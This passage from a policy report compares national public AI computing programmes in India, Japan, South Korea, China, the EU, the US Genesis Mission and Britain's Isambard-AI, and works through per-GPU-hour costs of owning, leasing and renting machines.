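By late 2025 the Indian government offered more than 38,000 accelerators and reported an average subsidised price of ₹65 (about 75 US cents) per GPU-hour. Prices vary by chip, and the newest usually cost more. At the average price, the 6 million GPU-hours used to train Apertus would cost a user about ₹390 million, or $4.5 million.

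The method was quick and required no construction. India had prices from suppliers ten months after approving the mission, about half the time Isambard-AI took from contract to launch. But when ministers announced the first 18,693 chips on suppliers' lists, they said only about 10,000 were available immediately. In February 2026 they promised a further 20,000.

Large awards can take much of the supply. Sarvam AI, a start-up that the government chose to build an Indian language model, received 4,096 NVIDIA H100s for six months. Running continuously, they would supply about 18 million GPU-hours, three times the amount used for Apertus. The government gets the model but does not keep the chips. If it ends the subsidy, users immediately lose the lower price, whereas Bristol or Jülich could keep a paid-for machine running for the cost of electricity and staff.

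### State machines and chip purchases in Japan and South Korea

Japan has long owned computers that outsiders can use to train AI models. Its National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology opened ABCI 3.0, the third version of its AI cloud, in January 2025 with 6,128 NVIDIA H200 GPUs. Universities and companies pay for the time they use, so the state recovers some of its costs, but a researcher without a grant may find ABCI 3.0 harder to use than Britain's AIRR, which is free.

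In 2024 Japan's economy ministry promised up to ¥72.5 billion to five private companies building AI computing services. It also runs a separate programme that helps model developers pay for computing. The public research institute RIKEN plans to have the successor to the Fugaku supercomputer running around 2030. Fugaku has no GPUs, but its successor will include NVIDIA accelerators.

South Korea put more emphasis on buying chips quickly. A 2025 supplementary budget provided about ₩1.46 trillion (roughly $1 billion) for 13,136 accelerators, a mix of NVIDIA H200s and newer B200s. The state bought them, and three Korean cloud companies, Naver, Kakao and NHN, agreed to install and run them. Companies and researchers can apply for the government's share of the computing time. The cloud companies already had data centres and staff, so the state avoided much of the delay of building a new site.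 Korea also ordered a conventional national supercomputer with 8,496 GH200s, due to open in 2026, for its public science computing institute.

A larger Korean plan, for a national AI computing centre, drew no bids in two calls in 2025. Public bodies would have held 51 per cent and could have required private partners to buy back the public stake. After the government cut the public share to below 30 per cent and dropped the buy-back condition, a group led by Samsung SDS applied. It plans to have 15,000 accelerators by 2028 and 50,000 by 2030. Europe's gigafactories also rely on private builders and attach public conditions, so they may also struggle to attract investors if governments demand too much control in return for a minority of the funding.

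### China's effort to connect its computing centres

China began its "Eastern Data, Western Computing" programme in 2022, which steers data centres towards eight regional hubs and improves the network links between them. Most demand comes from eastern cities, but land and energy are cheaper in western provinces. Local governments, telecoms companies and private firms built many of the centres, and some officials had an incentive to approve projects before knowing who would use them.

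Estimates of idle capacity differ widely because they measure different things. In 2024 China's National Data Administration said that equipment filled about 63 per cent of the rack space at the hubs, but a full rack can still contain idle chips. In March 2025, MIT Technology Review cited Chinese media reports that up to 80 per cent of newly built computing capacity was unused. Reuters reported that July that centres were using only 20 to 30 per cent of their capacity, and that the government was planning a national service to sell the surplus. The press estimates do not come from a national audit, and demand for AI has grown since, so they do not establish how much capacity was idle in late 2026.

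The industry ministry wants public computing centres to use common standards and connect across the country by 2028. Customers could then use one system to find spare computing time in other provinces. This would work well for many separate jobs, including answering requests that can wait a little, but would help much less with training one large model, which needs tightly connected chips. The centres also use different chips, including Huawei's Ascend and several generations of NVIDIA's, which makes it harder to move jobs between them.

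### The programmes compared

The table separates machines and chips that users can already access from those that governments have only ordered or announced. Accelerator counts indicate scale, but speed varies greatly between chip types.

| Programme | Stage | Accelerators | Public money | Owner | Main users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER (EU and Germany) | **In service** since September 2025 | About 24,000 | About €500 million | EuroHPC | Researchers, public bodies, companies |
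| IndiaAI computing | **In service**, though not every listed chip may be ready | Over 38,000 on offer | About 44% of ₹103.7 billion | Private cloud companies | Start-ups, researchers, students, public bodies |
| ABCI 3.0 (Japan) | **In service** since January 2025 | 6,128 | Through a state research institute | The institute | Researchers and companies, for a fee |
| China's regional hubs | **In service**, with national links due by 2028 | No reliable total | National and local funds | State bodies and companies | Mainly companies and public bodies |
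| South Korea's 2025 purchase | **Ordered**, for delivery in stages | 13,136 | About ₩1.46 trillion | The state; private operators | Companies and researchers |
| EU gigafactories | **Announced**, bidding under way | At least 600,000 | Up to €10 billion planned, about €2 billion of it in the current budget | Mostly private consortia | Public users, smaller firms, paying customers |
| Canada's public AI supercomputer | **Announced**, applications closed | Not set | Up to C$890 million | University or non-profit, under Canadian control | Researchers and industrial laboratories |
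| South Korea's national AI centre | **Announced** | 15,000 by 2028, 50,000 by 2030 | A minority stake | Mostly private | Companies and researchers |

The announced gigafactories would have far more accelerators than all the counted machines in service, so a combined total would overstate what researchers have now.

### Time for testing models

The EU's 2024 law on AI Factories listed the "testing and validation of AI solutions" among its aims, according to the European Parliament's *EuroHPC initiative for start-ups to boost European leadership in trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2024). In context, this mainly means start-ups checking their own products. The law does not reserve computing capacity for a government tester, whereas Britain does so for AISI.

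The 2026 gigafactory regulation covers developing and running very large models but does not mention evaluating them. However, EuroHPC's board can write special access rules for security projects, and public bodies can use the EU's share of computing time for free. The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models, might therefore obtain time for tests if the board agreed, but it would have no guarantee of getting it before a company released a model.

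Canada, Japan, South Korea and India each announced an AI safety institute between February 2024 and January 2025, separately from their main computing programmes. None of Canada's three spending categories is for testing. India's mission has a separate strand for safe and trusted AI, and Indian public bodies can order subsidised GPU-hours. China requires security assessments for many public AI services, but its computing network is meant to supply and sell capacity, not to carry out those assessments.

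An evaluation of an openly released model could run on almost any of these machines. For an unreleased model, a private cloud company's control of the hardware in India would matter more than the low price, because the developer would have to trust both that company and the government testers with the weights.

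## The Genesis Mission and shared ownership of US laboratory machines, 2025 to 2026

NAIRR serves academics through university machines and donated services. The largest public supercomputers in the United States belong to the Energy Department's national laboratories. In *Executive Order 14363* (2025), issued on 24 November, President Trump ordered the department to join these machines into one system for doing science with AI, and named the effort the Genesis Mission. To add computers quickly, the department has also made deals in which companies pay for part of a laboratory's machine and receive part of its computing time.

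### What the order requires

The system's formal name is the American Science and Security Platform. The department must bring together its supercomputers, secure cloud computers, AI models and agents, simulation programs, scientific data, and laboratories where robots can run experiments under an AI's direction. It must also vet everyone who uses the platform and set rules for who owns the resulting inventions. The order set these deadlines:

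| Deadline | Task |
|---|---|
| 23 January 2026 | List at least 20 scientific challenges of national importance |
| 22 February | Identify the computing, storage and networks available |
| 24 March | Choose the first datasets and models, and plan how to add others |
| 22 July | Review the laboratories' capacity for robotic experiments |
| 21 August | Try to show the platform working on at least one challenge |
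| 24 November | Send the President a first annual report |

The order provides no money, and most of its tasks depend on what Congress appropriates. The early deadlines mainly required the department to identify what it already had.

The platform has to work on open, restricted and classified systems. The Department of Energy's Office of Science funds the teams that build the open side, according to slides the department prepared for applicants. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the nuclear stockpile, funds its own teams. Both sides can use the same software designs, but university researchers on the open side get no access to weapons data.

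The Department of Energy plans, according to its factsheet on the platform's infrastructure, to train models with up to a trillion parameters, keep hundreds of agents working on long scientific tasks, and process trillions of tokens a minute. At 2 trillion tokens a minute, the platform would take less than eight minutes to process as much text as Switzerland's Apertus model was trained on. Lux, the mission's first new supercomputer, has about 4,000 accelerators. For Lux to reach that rate by itself, each accelerator would have to process more than 8 million tokens a second, so the department will need far more hardware or much smaller models.

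### Four new machines

The department has announced four machines for the mission, two at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and two at Argonne in Illinois. They add to the laboratories' existing supercomputers, such as Frontier.

| Machine | Laboratory | Companies | Arrangement | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lux | Oak Ridge | AMD, HPE, Oracle | Co-investment; the laboratory leases and runs it | In service |
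| Discovery | Oak Ridge | HPE, AMD | Competitive purchase | Due in 2028 |
| Equinox | Argonne | NVIDIA, Oracle | Public-private partnership | Announced; under construction in May |
| Solstice | Argonne | NVIDIA, Oracle | Public-private partnership | Announced; under construction in May |

Lux has more than 500 nodes, each with eight AMD MI355X accelerators. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, which runs it, rates it at 20 exaflops in 8-bit arithmetic and 0.317 exaflops in 64-bit. The 8-bit rating is close to the 21 exaflops quoted for Isambard-AI, although the Isambard-AI figure assumes sparsity. In November 2026 Lux entered the world ranking of supercomputers in 14th place.

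Discovery will replace Frontier as Oak Ridge National Laboratory's main machine. According to the laboratory's *ORNL, AMD and HPE to deliver DOE’s newest AI supercomputers*, every part of the system will perform much better than Frontier's. AMD says its chips will have full native 64-bit arithmetic, so Discovery should suit simulations as well as AI.

Less is public about the Argonne machines. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist who keeps critical notes on the mission, puts Equinox at about 10,000 accelerators. However, he gives the same number for Lux, which opened with less than half that many. The Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026), a fact sheet for the mission's first anniversary, lists one deployed supercomputer, Lux, among the year's milestones.

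### A research task on the platform

Researchers reach the machines through the American Science Cloud, shared software that Oak Ridge leads. Its common interfaces let users find data, models and computing without knowing which laboratory holds them. Its 17 initial infrastructure partners include the large computing centres, the network that connects the laboratories, and several data archives. Commercial cloud companies can also supply capacity.

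A second group, the Transformational AI Models Consortium (ModCon), prepares what runs on the machines. Some of its teams build and evaluate models and agents. Others find scientific data, clean it and standardize its format, or draft standard agreements so that a laboratory and a company don't have to negotiate each partnership from scratch.

GridFM 2.0, a project that Brookhaven National Laboratory leads, aims to simulate up to a billion electricity grid scenarios in 24 hours, or about 11,600 a second. Conventional simulation solves the equations for each scenario and is too slow for this. Researchers can instead train a surrogate, an AI model that imitates the simulation much faster but less exactly. On the platform's published design, such a project could proceed as follows:

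1. The researchers sign in. The cloud software checks their identity, the data they may see and the computing time in their award.
2. They search the shared catalogue for records of demand, faults and equipment. ModCon's tools put the records into one format, and any confidential data stays in a secure enclave, a separate protected part of the system.
3. Frontier runs conventional simulations to produce worked examples, and writes the results to Orion, Oak Ridge's 600-petabyte storage system.
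4. Lux reads the examples directly from Orion and trains the surrogate on them.
5. The surrogate works through new scenarios. Agents look for dangerous combinations, such as a heatwave during a power station outage, and choose related cases to run next.
6. Frontier repeats the worst cases with the full equations, because a surrogate can be badly wrong about events unlike its training examples. The researchers then add the tested model to the catalogue for others to use.

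Moving between simulation and training is easiest when both machines share storage, as they do at Oak Ridge. A project that also needs data or instruments at another laboratory depends on the network, compatible formats and each site's security rules. Georgia Tourassi, who directs computing at Oak Ridge, said the cloud is meant to help scientists avoid rebuilding what others have already made, according to GovCIO Media's *Genesis Mission Spurs New Government-Industry Partnership Model* (2026).

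Lux and Frontier have the same security level, which permits export-controlled programs and data. Oak Ridge plans to add the stricter controls to Lux that protected health information requires. Until then, Lux could not run one of the mission's medical projects, which would train models on veterans' health records and genomes.

### How Oak Ridge and the companies share Lux

When a laboratory buys a supercomputer, it normally holds a competition, pays the winner and controls the computing time. For Lux, the department and its partners both invested. Oak Ridge leases the machine instead of buying it, and supplies the building, power, cooling and operators. It also provides scientific data that companies can't get elsewhere.

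Oak Ridge expects Lux to provide 3.5 million node-hours a year, about 80 per cent of the theoretical maximum. With eight accelerators in each node:

3.5 million × 8 = 28 million GPU-hours a year

The Genesis Mission gets half of this, or 14 million GPU-hours. If the 297 research projects that the department had chosen by October 2026 shared it equally, each would have about 47,000 GPU-hours, enough to run between five and six chips all year. Projects can also use the department's other supercomputers and the companies' donated services, but Lux alone does not give most projects much more than the four GPUs available to a typical academic.

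Paying customers get the other half, at the rate the department charges users of its facilities. AMD will use some of that time to develop and test its own products. It will offer some to partners and help them tune their software. A customer must buy at least 175,000 node-hours in six months, enough to run about 40 nodes continuously. Five customers at that minimum would use the entire paid half, leaving none for AMD. This suits large companies and agencies better than a start-up that needs a few chips for a month.

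Both sides gain something they would struggle to get alone. The laboratory gets new chips without paying the full price upfront. AMD gets a powered site with experienced staff, and access to scientists whose work may improve its software and persuade others to buy its chips. AMD has invited researchers with funded projects to bring it their models and data problems.

Oak Ridge risks paying rent and electricity bills for a machine that it may not own when the lease ends. It has also given up half the machine's time, so it cannot simply reassign those hours if demand from scientists grows. The companies have money tied up in chips that newer ones will soon outperform, and they depend partly on customers who must accept a government laboratory's rules. The terms for leaving early are important, but public descriptions of the deal do not give them for either side.

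The Department of Energy's main reason for the new partnership model was speed. *Energy Department Announces New Public-Private Partnership Model, Two Supercomputers* (2025) said the model would cut the time needed to set up a supercomputer from years to months, and promised Lux for early 2026. In May, Tourassi expected Lux to be working by July, and AMD later said it expected an October start. By mid-November, the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility was telling researchers that they could use Lux.

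Lux missed its first target date by more than six months but arrived about a year after its announcement, compared with 21 months from contract to launch for Isambard-AI. Shared ownership may not explain the difference, because Lux uses chips already on sale and a site with existing power and cooling, while Isambard-AI needed new buildings in Bristol. Cambridge's Zenith, which uses the same AMD chip as Lux, opened five months after the British government announced its funding, without a co-investment deal. Zenith is smaller, but its speed suggests that buying available hardware may save more time than sharing ownership.

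### From 26 challenges to 297 projects

The department's list of 26 national challenges determines which research gets money and access. The challenges include a faster route to fusion power, AI-run laboratories and a searchable archive of eight decades of nuclear research. Some have numerical targets. For the electricity grid, the department wants planning decisions made 20 to 100 times faster and cost and reliability improved by up to 10 per cent.

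In March 2026 the department invited proposals for $293 million of research. The call covered 17 of the challenges and four needs of the platform, such as adapting old simulation programs to new machines. The National Nuclear Security Administration handled the security challenges separately. Each applicant had to choose a main topic, and each topic belonged to particular offices within the department. An idea outside the list had little chance in this round unless applicants could present it as part of a listed topic.

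The department offered two sizes of award:

- Phase I pays a small team $500,000 to $750,000 over nine months to test AI in one research process. The team must measure whether AI gives it an advantage, and the department decides after six months, or nine with an extension, whether the project may compete for more.
- Phase II pays $6 million to $15 million over three years. Teams could apply directly if they already had results of the kind that Phase I is meant to produce.

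The Department of Energy received more than 5,000 submissions in six weeks and selected 278 projects on 22 July. Universities led 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four. The department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026) lists 342 participating institutions, including 157 companies and 142 universities. Some press reports mistook these institutions for members of the Genesis Mission Consortium, a separate partnership that then consisted of the 17 national laboratories, five nuclear weapons sites and 41 outside organisations.

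All 342 organisations were to receive access to the American Science Cloud, according to GovCIO Media's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research* (2026). In this round, researchers can get access only through an award, whereas they could request time on NAIRR directly. Selection did not guarantee funding, because the department could still withdraw during negotiations.

In October the department added 12 Phase II projects, worth $159 million in total, and six Phase I projects. The larger awards include a simulation of Commonwealth Fusion Systems' demonstration reactor and a University of California San Diego plan to expand the database of RNA structures fivefold, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). By then, the portfolio had 297 projects at 369 institutions.

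The number of challenges also grew from 26 to 33 as other agencies joined, with additions in medicine, space and national security. Much more research now fits the list, but it is harder to tell from it what the government would fund first if money ran short.

### Public money and partners' pledges

Announcements about Genesis mix government spending with the value of services that companies have promised. The largest figures are:

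| Date | Amount | What it consists of |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Over $320 million | Energy Department awards |
| March 2026 | $293 million | Energy Department research call |
| July 2026 | Over $5 billion | Commitments from more than 15 federal agencies |
| July 2026 | Over $800 million | Partners' credits, model access, expertise and some direct funding |
| November 2026 | $2.5 billion | Partners' AI tools and computing |

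The first $320 million came from President Trump's 2025 tax law and other money Congress had already given the department, according to insideHPC's *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science* (2025). Lockwood lists $40 million of it for the American Science Cloud and $30 million for ModCon. The same package included $79 million for SciDAC, an established programme for scientific computing, and $16 million for DIII-D, a fusion experiment.

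The $293 million will not cover all the projects chosen since. One nuclear energy award is worth $60 million over three years, four times the top of the published range. If every other project receives only the minimum award, the total, including October's $159 million, is about $360 million, so the department must draw on other funds or future budgets.

The $5 billion is the hardest figure to interpret because the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) does not separate new money from existing programmes. It says agencies will contribute awards, funding opportunities, datasets and research facilities. Skinner, writing for the innovation policy group SSTI, identifies three parts from the National Science Foundation: $400 million over four years for 20 laboratories that researchers can operate remotely, $83 million for data centres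 and related planning, and a $100 million call for AI datasets. These make up about 12 per cent of the total.

In July the Department of Energy (2026) valued partners' pledges at over $800 million, but it cannot spend them as it likes. Microsoft, for example, offered $40 million in credit that researchers can spend only on its cloud and AI services, over three years, and $20 million in engineering and other support, according to *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026).

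The $2.5 billion reported in November probably includes the earlier $800 million, so the two should not be added. The $2.5 billion is about four times the total of the Energy Department's first two funding rounds, but this comparison leaves out the public cost of running the laboratories and leasing Lux. The department put total investment in Lux and Discovery at more than $1 billion, which also combines public and private money.

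### Did Genesis take money from other research?

Lockwood argues that the mission began with no additional funding and that the department relabelled existing programmes. The December package included older programmes, which supports this claim. Lockwood also says that the $293 million came out of various offices' research budgets, and that scientists then had to compete to win it back for AI projects. That claim rests on Lockwood's understanding of the budget, without documents that trace the transfers.

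Darío Gil, the under secretary who leads the mission, has rejected reports that his office is diverting research funds (Zhang 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). Comparing each office's budget before and after the order would settle much of this dispute. A programme's new label alone is weak evidence of harm, since its work may be the same. Scientists would lose if the department cut projects that do not use AI to pay for those that do.

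Lockwood also thinks the order's priorities, which include manufacturing, biotechnology and nuclear energy, implicitly downgrade basic science. The awards only partly support this. The call for proposals included particle physics and cosmology, and in October a team led by MIT won funding to speed up calculations about the basic constituents of matter. But these projects had to give AI a central role, which excludes much basic research.

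### Vendors and open results

By May 2026 the department had agreements with 24 companies. Energy Secretary Chris Wright described the approach as avoiding a long process: "let's make a business deal that works for industry and government". The department described Discovery as a competitive purchase but presented Lux as an example of its new model. Without a competition, taxpayers have less evidence that the government got the best terms available.

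Companies also have a role in choosing research partners. Lockwood says that proposals in practice needed an industrial collaborator willing to sign a binding letter of commitment, whereas earlier calls had accepted a general statement of support. This gives researchers firmer access to private expertise, but it could discourage work that no company wants to join, such as a study showing that a supplier's product performs badly.

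Wright responds that the government will not design or build the biggest machines itself, so both sides need to work together quickly. That justifies using private suppliers, but not choosing them without competition. The department's choice of hardware gives it better protection against dependence on one supplier, since Oak Ridge uses AMD chips and Argonne uses NVIDIA chips. Universities and laboratories lead 92 per cent of the first 278 projects, so companies have not taken over the research, although Oracle is a partner in three of the four machines.

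How much of the work becomes public will depend on the agreements that the Department of Energy makes with each partner. The order requires the department to protect trade secrets and set terms for licensing inventions. It does not require publication of project results or of the annual report to the President. Half of the computing time on Lux is for proprietary work, and paying customers can keep the results private. However, the department has announced scientific models, developed with companies, whose open weights other researchers could download and examine.

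### Can AI double research productivity?

The department wants to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade, which requires growth of about 7.2 per cent a year. The executive order does not contain this target, and officials have described it in different ways. In July 2026 the White House spoke of doubling the country's research and development output. A government could double output by spending twice as much, without raising productivity.

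Neither is easy to measure, because the number of papers can rise without a matching rise in knowledge, and the value of a discovery may take decades to appear. The headline figures in the department's anniversary fact sheet are counts of projects, institutions, pledges and machines. The department's requirement that Phase I teams measure AI's advantage is more useful, because those measurements could show which research tasks have become faster or better.

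Greatly speeding up one task may do little to shorten a whole project. AMD says researchers using Frontier cut an analysis of plant images from 168 hours to less than a minute. If that analysis were part of a year-long study and the other steps took as long as before, the study would finish only about 2 per cent sooner. The department's plan for AI-run laboratories addresses this problem by trying to speed up the experiments as well as the computing, though some experiments will still have to wait for a crop to grow or a patient to respond to treatment.

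## What the machines cost and what happens when they age

Isambard-AI cost Britain £225 million to build and will cost roughly £75 million to run for five years, according to TechFinitive's *Six Isambard-AI supercomputer facts you need to know*. eeNews Europe's *UK switches on its AI supercomputer* reported that the £225 million includes the five years of running costs, but the larger total of about £300 million is more likely because it fits the designers' lifetime estimate.

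### Costs beyond the purchase price

Chips are the biggest part of the cost of building Isambard-AI. Simon McIntosh-Smith, who directs the Bristol centre, values each one at about £25,000, according to the University of Bristol's *One year of Isambard-AI, the UK's fastest AI supercomputer*. At that price, the 5,448 chips make up £136 million of the £225 million total, or about 60 per cent. The rest went on the network, storage, cooling and premises.

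Snapp-Childs, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the value of advanced computing infrastructure for supporting research*, give a formula for the full cost of a machine that a university owns:

total cost = purchase + maintenance + administrators' pay + electricity + space

The electricity term is the computers' average power multiplied by an allowance for cooling, the price of electricity and the hours of use. Isambard-AI has a 5-megawatt grid connection, according to Electrical Review's *NGED delivers 5 MW grid connection to UK's most powerful AI supercomputer* (2025). If it drew the full 5 megawatts all year, it would use 43.8 million kilowatt-hours, which would cost £8.8 million at an assumed 20p each. The Bristol centre has about 35 staff, who would cost £2.8 million at an assumed £80,000 each. Electricity and staff together make up £11.6 million of the roughly £15 million a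 year, and the rest has to cover repairs, software and everything else.

The formula counts only the staff who administer the system. It omits those who help researchers adapt their programs, and a university needs such people whether it owns or rents chips.

Politicians fund new supercomputers more readily than their upkeep, which attracts less publicity. Funding rules add to the problem. UK Research and Innovation's (UKRI) Infrastructure Fund pays for large new facilities but not for operating them, according to *DSIT’s investment in research infrastructure* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog. Where UKRI owns the facility, its individual research councils have to cover the running costs.

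In one of the auditors' examples, UKRI spent £46 million of a £49 million budget upgrading a plane for atmospheric research, then decided in February 2026 to stop paying for it to fly, partly because the research council responsible would have had to cut other work. English universities also struggle with upkeep, and restoring all the research facilities they own would cost an estimated £5.6 billion.

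### The cost of a GPU-hour

A hypothetical machine a little smaller than Isambard-AI has 5,000 chips and costs £200 million, including its building, plus £14 million a year to run. Users keep it busy 80 per cent of the time for five years.

£200 million + (5 × £14 million) = £270 million

5,000 chips × 8,760 hours × 5 years × 0.8 = 175 million GPU-hours

£270 million ÷ 175 million = £1.54 per GPU-hour

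The result changes a good deal with use and working life:

| Working life | Share of time in use | Total cost | GPU-hours | Cost per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 80% | £270 million | 175 million | £1.54 |
| 5 years | 50% | £270 million | 110 million | £2.47 |
| 3 years | 80% | £242 million | 105 million | £2.30 |
| 3 years | 50% | £242 million | 66 million | £3.68 |

The drop in use from 80 to 50 per cent adds 93p to the cost of each hour. Doubling the electricity price from 20p to 40p would add only about 23p, and borrowing the purchase price at 4 per cent interest would add 14p. *Ownership vs Rental*, an online calculator with default values for Ireland, initially sets use at 65 per cent, which would make the cost here £1.90 an hour.

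The example slightly overstates the cost of a machine with a short life, because it assigns the full cost of the building to the first set of chips. It also assumes constant running costs, although idle chips draw less power.

Users receive this computing time free. On these figures, the maximum award to a British start-up, 1 million GPU-hours, costs the state about £1.5 million. Isambard-AI supported around 1,000 projects in its first year, according to the University of Bristol's *One year on, UK's most powerful AI supercomputer is driving breakthroughs*. If the projects had shared its 38 million GPU-hours equally, each would have received computing worth about £59,000.

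In the summer of 2026, Amazon's cloud business AWS charged $4.72 an hour in London for a reserved H100, the same accelerator used in Isambard-AI's chips, according to *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing*. At $1.33 to the pound, that is £3.54, more than twice the cost of an hour on the well-used machine. Renting from Amazon would be cheaper only if the owned machine were busy less than 35 per cent of the time over a five-year life.

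Smaller cloud companies charge less. In mid-October, the H100 rented for $2.74 an hour (£2.06) in an index of actual deals, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At £2.06, renting is cheaper than owning in every row of the table except the first, and owning is cheaper only if the machine is busy at least 60 per cent of the time.

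None of these rents includes support staff. AWS charges for a whole reservation in advance, so a customer who leaves a fifth of it idle pays £4.43 for each useful hour at the London price.

Rental prices are also hard to predict. AWS cut its pay-as-you-go H100 price by up to 45 per cent in June 2025, according to its *Pricing and usage model updates for Amazon EC2 instances* (2025). A year later, Converge Digest's *AWS Raises EC2 Prices by About 20% for AI GPU Reservations* (2026) reported that AWS had raised the price of reserved chips by about 20 per cent, its second increase of 2026. By November, the rent for a newer chip, the B200, was 28 per cent higher than in May for immediate use and 14 per cent higher on two-year contracts, according to TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*. That same month, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described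 a sudden surplus. Rents may have peaked between May and November, which would make both reports correct.

A government that buys a machine fixes about three-quarters of its five-year cost on the first day, whereas if it rents, it has to guess what it will pay in the third year.

### How long to keep an old machine

Once the state has bought a machine, the purchase price should no longer affect the decision to keep it running. In the example, running costs are 40p per GPU-hour, so an old machine is worth keeping while a GPU-hour on it is worth more than that, unless newer chips could make better use of the same building and power supply.

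The rental market suggests that chips can stay useful for at least four years. The H100 went on sale in September 2022. In early September 2026 it rented for $3.28 an hour, up 22 per cent in a month and about half the price of a B200, according to *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026). The investor Michael Burry argued in 2025 that technology companies exaggerate how long their chips will last and so overstate their profits. The September price is only weak evidence against his claim, because buyers turned to the H100 when they could not get newer chips. A surplus of new chips would push the H100's rental price down again.

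A machine loses its value for leading research while it is still useful for other work. ARCHER2, Britain's national supercomputer at Edinburgh, was the world's 22nd fastest when it opened in 2021. By 2026 the National Audit Office considered it less able to support world-leading work. Ageing AI machines can move to lighter work such as teaching and running trained models. Bristol is already preparing a service that will run models for users on Isambard-AI.

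Replacing a machine can take as long as the machine lasts. The University of Bristol says a project like Isambard-AI usually takes four to five years, though Bristol finished in under two. Approvals take up part of that time. Willetts (2024) found in *Independent Review of the DSIT business case and approvals process* that the department's approvals could take well over a year, and that the business cases in one sample averaged 249 pages. At the usual pace, officials would need to start planning a successor when the current machine opens.

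The government started replacing ARCHER2 too late to avoid a gap between the two machines. Several reviews from 2020 onwards called for much more powerful computing, but the government did not fund it until 2025. The replacement's budget of up to £750 million includes contingency and five years of operation. In March 2026 UKRI expected to close ARCHER2 that November, at least 13 months before the replacement starts. The gap may be longer, since ARCHER2 arrived 18 months late when its new hardware and software needed more testing than planned.

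In July 2025 DSIT warned that most of Britain's public research computers, not just ARCHER2, would reach the end of their lives within 18 months.

### Owning, leasing, renting, subsidies and gifts

| Method | Cost | Speed | Control | Sensitive work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own (Isambard-AI) | Low per hour if busy; large initial payment | Two to five years; less on a ready site | The state decides who gets time | Suitable if building, staff and software meet the security rules |
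| Lease (Lux at Oak Ridge) | Spread over the lease | About a year, with site and power ready | Depends on the contract; the machine may leave when it ends | Suitable if the state runs it on its own site |
| Rent cloud time | Usually high per hour; nothing between rentals | Fast for a few chips, slow for thousands | The supplier runs the hardware and sets the price | Possible in specially approved data centres |
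| Subsidise users (India) | Part of the rental price | Months | The state chooses who qualifies; suppliers run the chips | Depends on each supplier |
| Accept donations (NAIRR pilot) | Little cash, but staff time to match users with gifts | Months | The donor can stop giving | Poor, unless the donor accepts outside controls |

Renting is best for demand that comes and goes. Each chip in the example costs about £10,800 a year to own. If researchers need it for only two months of the year, owning it costs £7.40 per hour of use, twice Amazon's London price. A government can therefore save money by owning enough chips for its steady workload and renting the rest at busy times. DSIT plans a similar mixture for AIRR.

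Renting thousands of chips is no longer quick. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the company's large blocks of capacity had mostly sold out through 2027, according to InfoQ's *AWS Capacity Largely Sold Out Through 2027, With On Demand Headroom Reserved* (2026). Amazon still holds some capacity back for smaller, immediate orders. A government that wanted 5,000 of Amazon's chips next year might wait about as long as Bristol took to build Isambard-AI.

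Large cloud customers must now often commit for several years, according to *Cloud cost management gets insurance backing in the AI era* (Stevens, 2026). The article draws on an interview with Aran Khanna of Archera, a company that sells help with cloud costs. Multi-year contracts remove much of the flexibility that made renting attractive, and a department with a one-year budget may be unable to sign them.

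Renting is sometimes the better choice for sensitive work. Snapp-Childs and colleagues list regulated health data among the reasons American universities rent cloud services. A small university may lack the staff to run a secure system, while a large supplier can spread the cost of those staff over many customers. AWS charges only about 4 per cent more for a B200 in GovCloud, its separate service for US government work, than in its ordinary American data centres. However, a tester handling secret weights would still have to trust the cloud company with them.

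### Budgets shorter than a machine's life

A supercomputer that takes three years to plan and runs for five needs eight years of funding. The US Congress sets most research budgets each year. Britain's current settlement gives UKRI £38.6 billion for the four years to March 2030, but AIRR's next large machine will not reach full service until the last of those years. In March 2026 only two programmes under DSIT had budgets extending beyond the settlement. One was the National Quantum Computing Centre, with £287 million over ten years.

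An approved multi-year budget can still be difficult to spend well. Between November 2023 and July 2025, UKRI stopped Infrastructure Fund projects from bringing spending forward because it expected to exceed its total budget. Some projects were running late, and others that were ready to spend sooner could not use the unspent money. Over two years, the fund underspent its budget by £81 million, or 18 per cent. UKRI promised each project its full amount but did not add the unspent money to the fund's later budgets, so new projects will have less.

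UKRI calculated that it should spend about £470 million a year through the fund, in 2024–25 prices, but after the 2025 Spending Review it allocated an average of £265 million a year. That December it dropped four projects it had already approved and announced. A new government can also cancel a machine, as Labour did at Edinburgh in 2024, though it later reversed the decision.

Uncertain funding encourages optimistic bids. The National Audit Office found that research councils had an incentive to understate costs and risks because they wanted funding for the projects they proposed. UKRI fixed some budgets before designs were ready. Paying in stages would let officials revise the cost as they learned more, but a council may prefer to secure all the money at once in case the next stage is never funded.

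Shortages also change who gets computing time. During the gap at Edinburgh, UKRI plans to give ARCHER2's users priority on other machines, so those machines' existing users may wait longer. DSIT adopted AIRR's preference for large, ambitious projects while expanding the programme, though that preference would also suit a tight budget.

DSIT's criticism of schemes that prioritise keeping machines busy is reasonable, because a machine can be fully occupied with poor projects. But operators care about use because idle time costs money. If the example machine kept a tenth of its capacity free for urgent work, such as testing a model before release, its use would fall to 70 per cent and the cost of each remaining GPU-hour would rise by 22p, to £1.76. That may be worth paying to test a model quickly, but the programme should budget for it.

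### Do public computers pay for themselves?

Most studies of returns measure either whether a public service costs less than the same service bought commercially or whether the research it supports is worth the money. The evidence that public computing costs less is much stronger.

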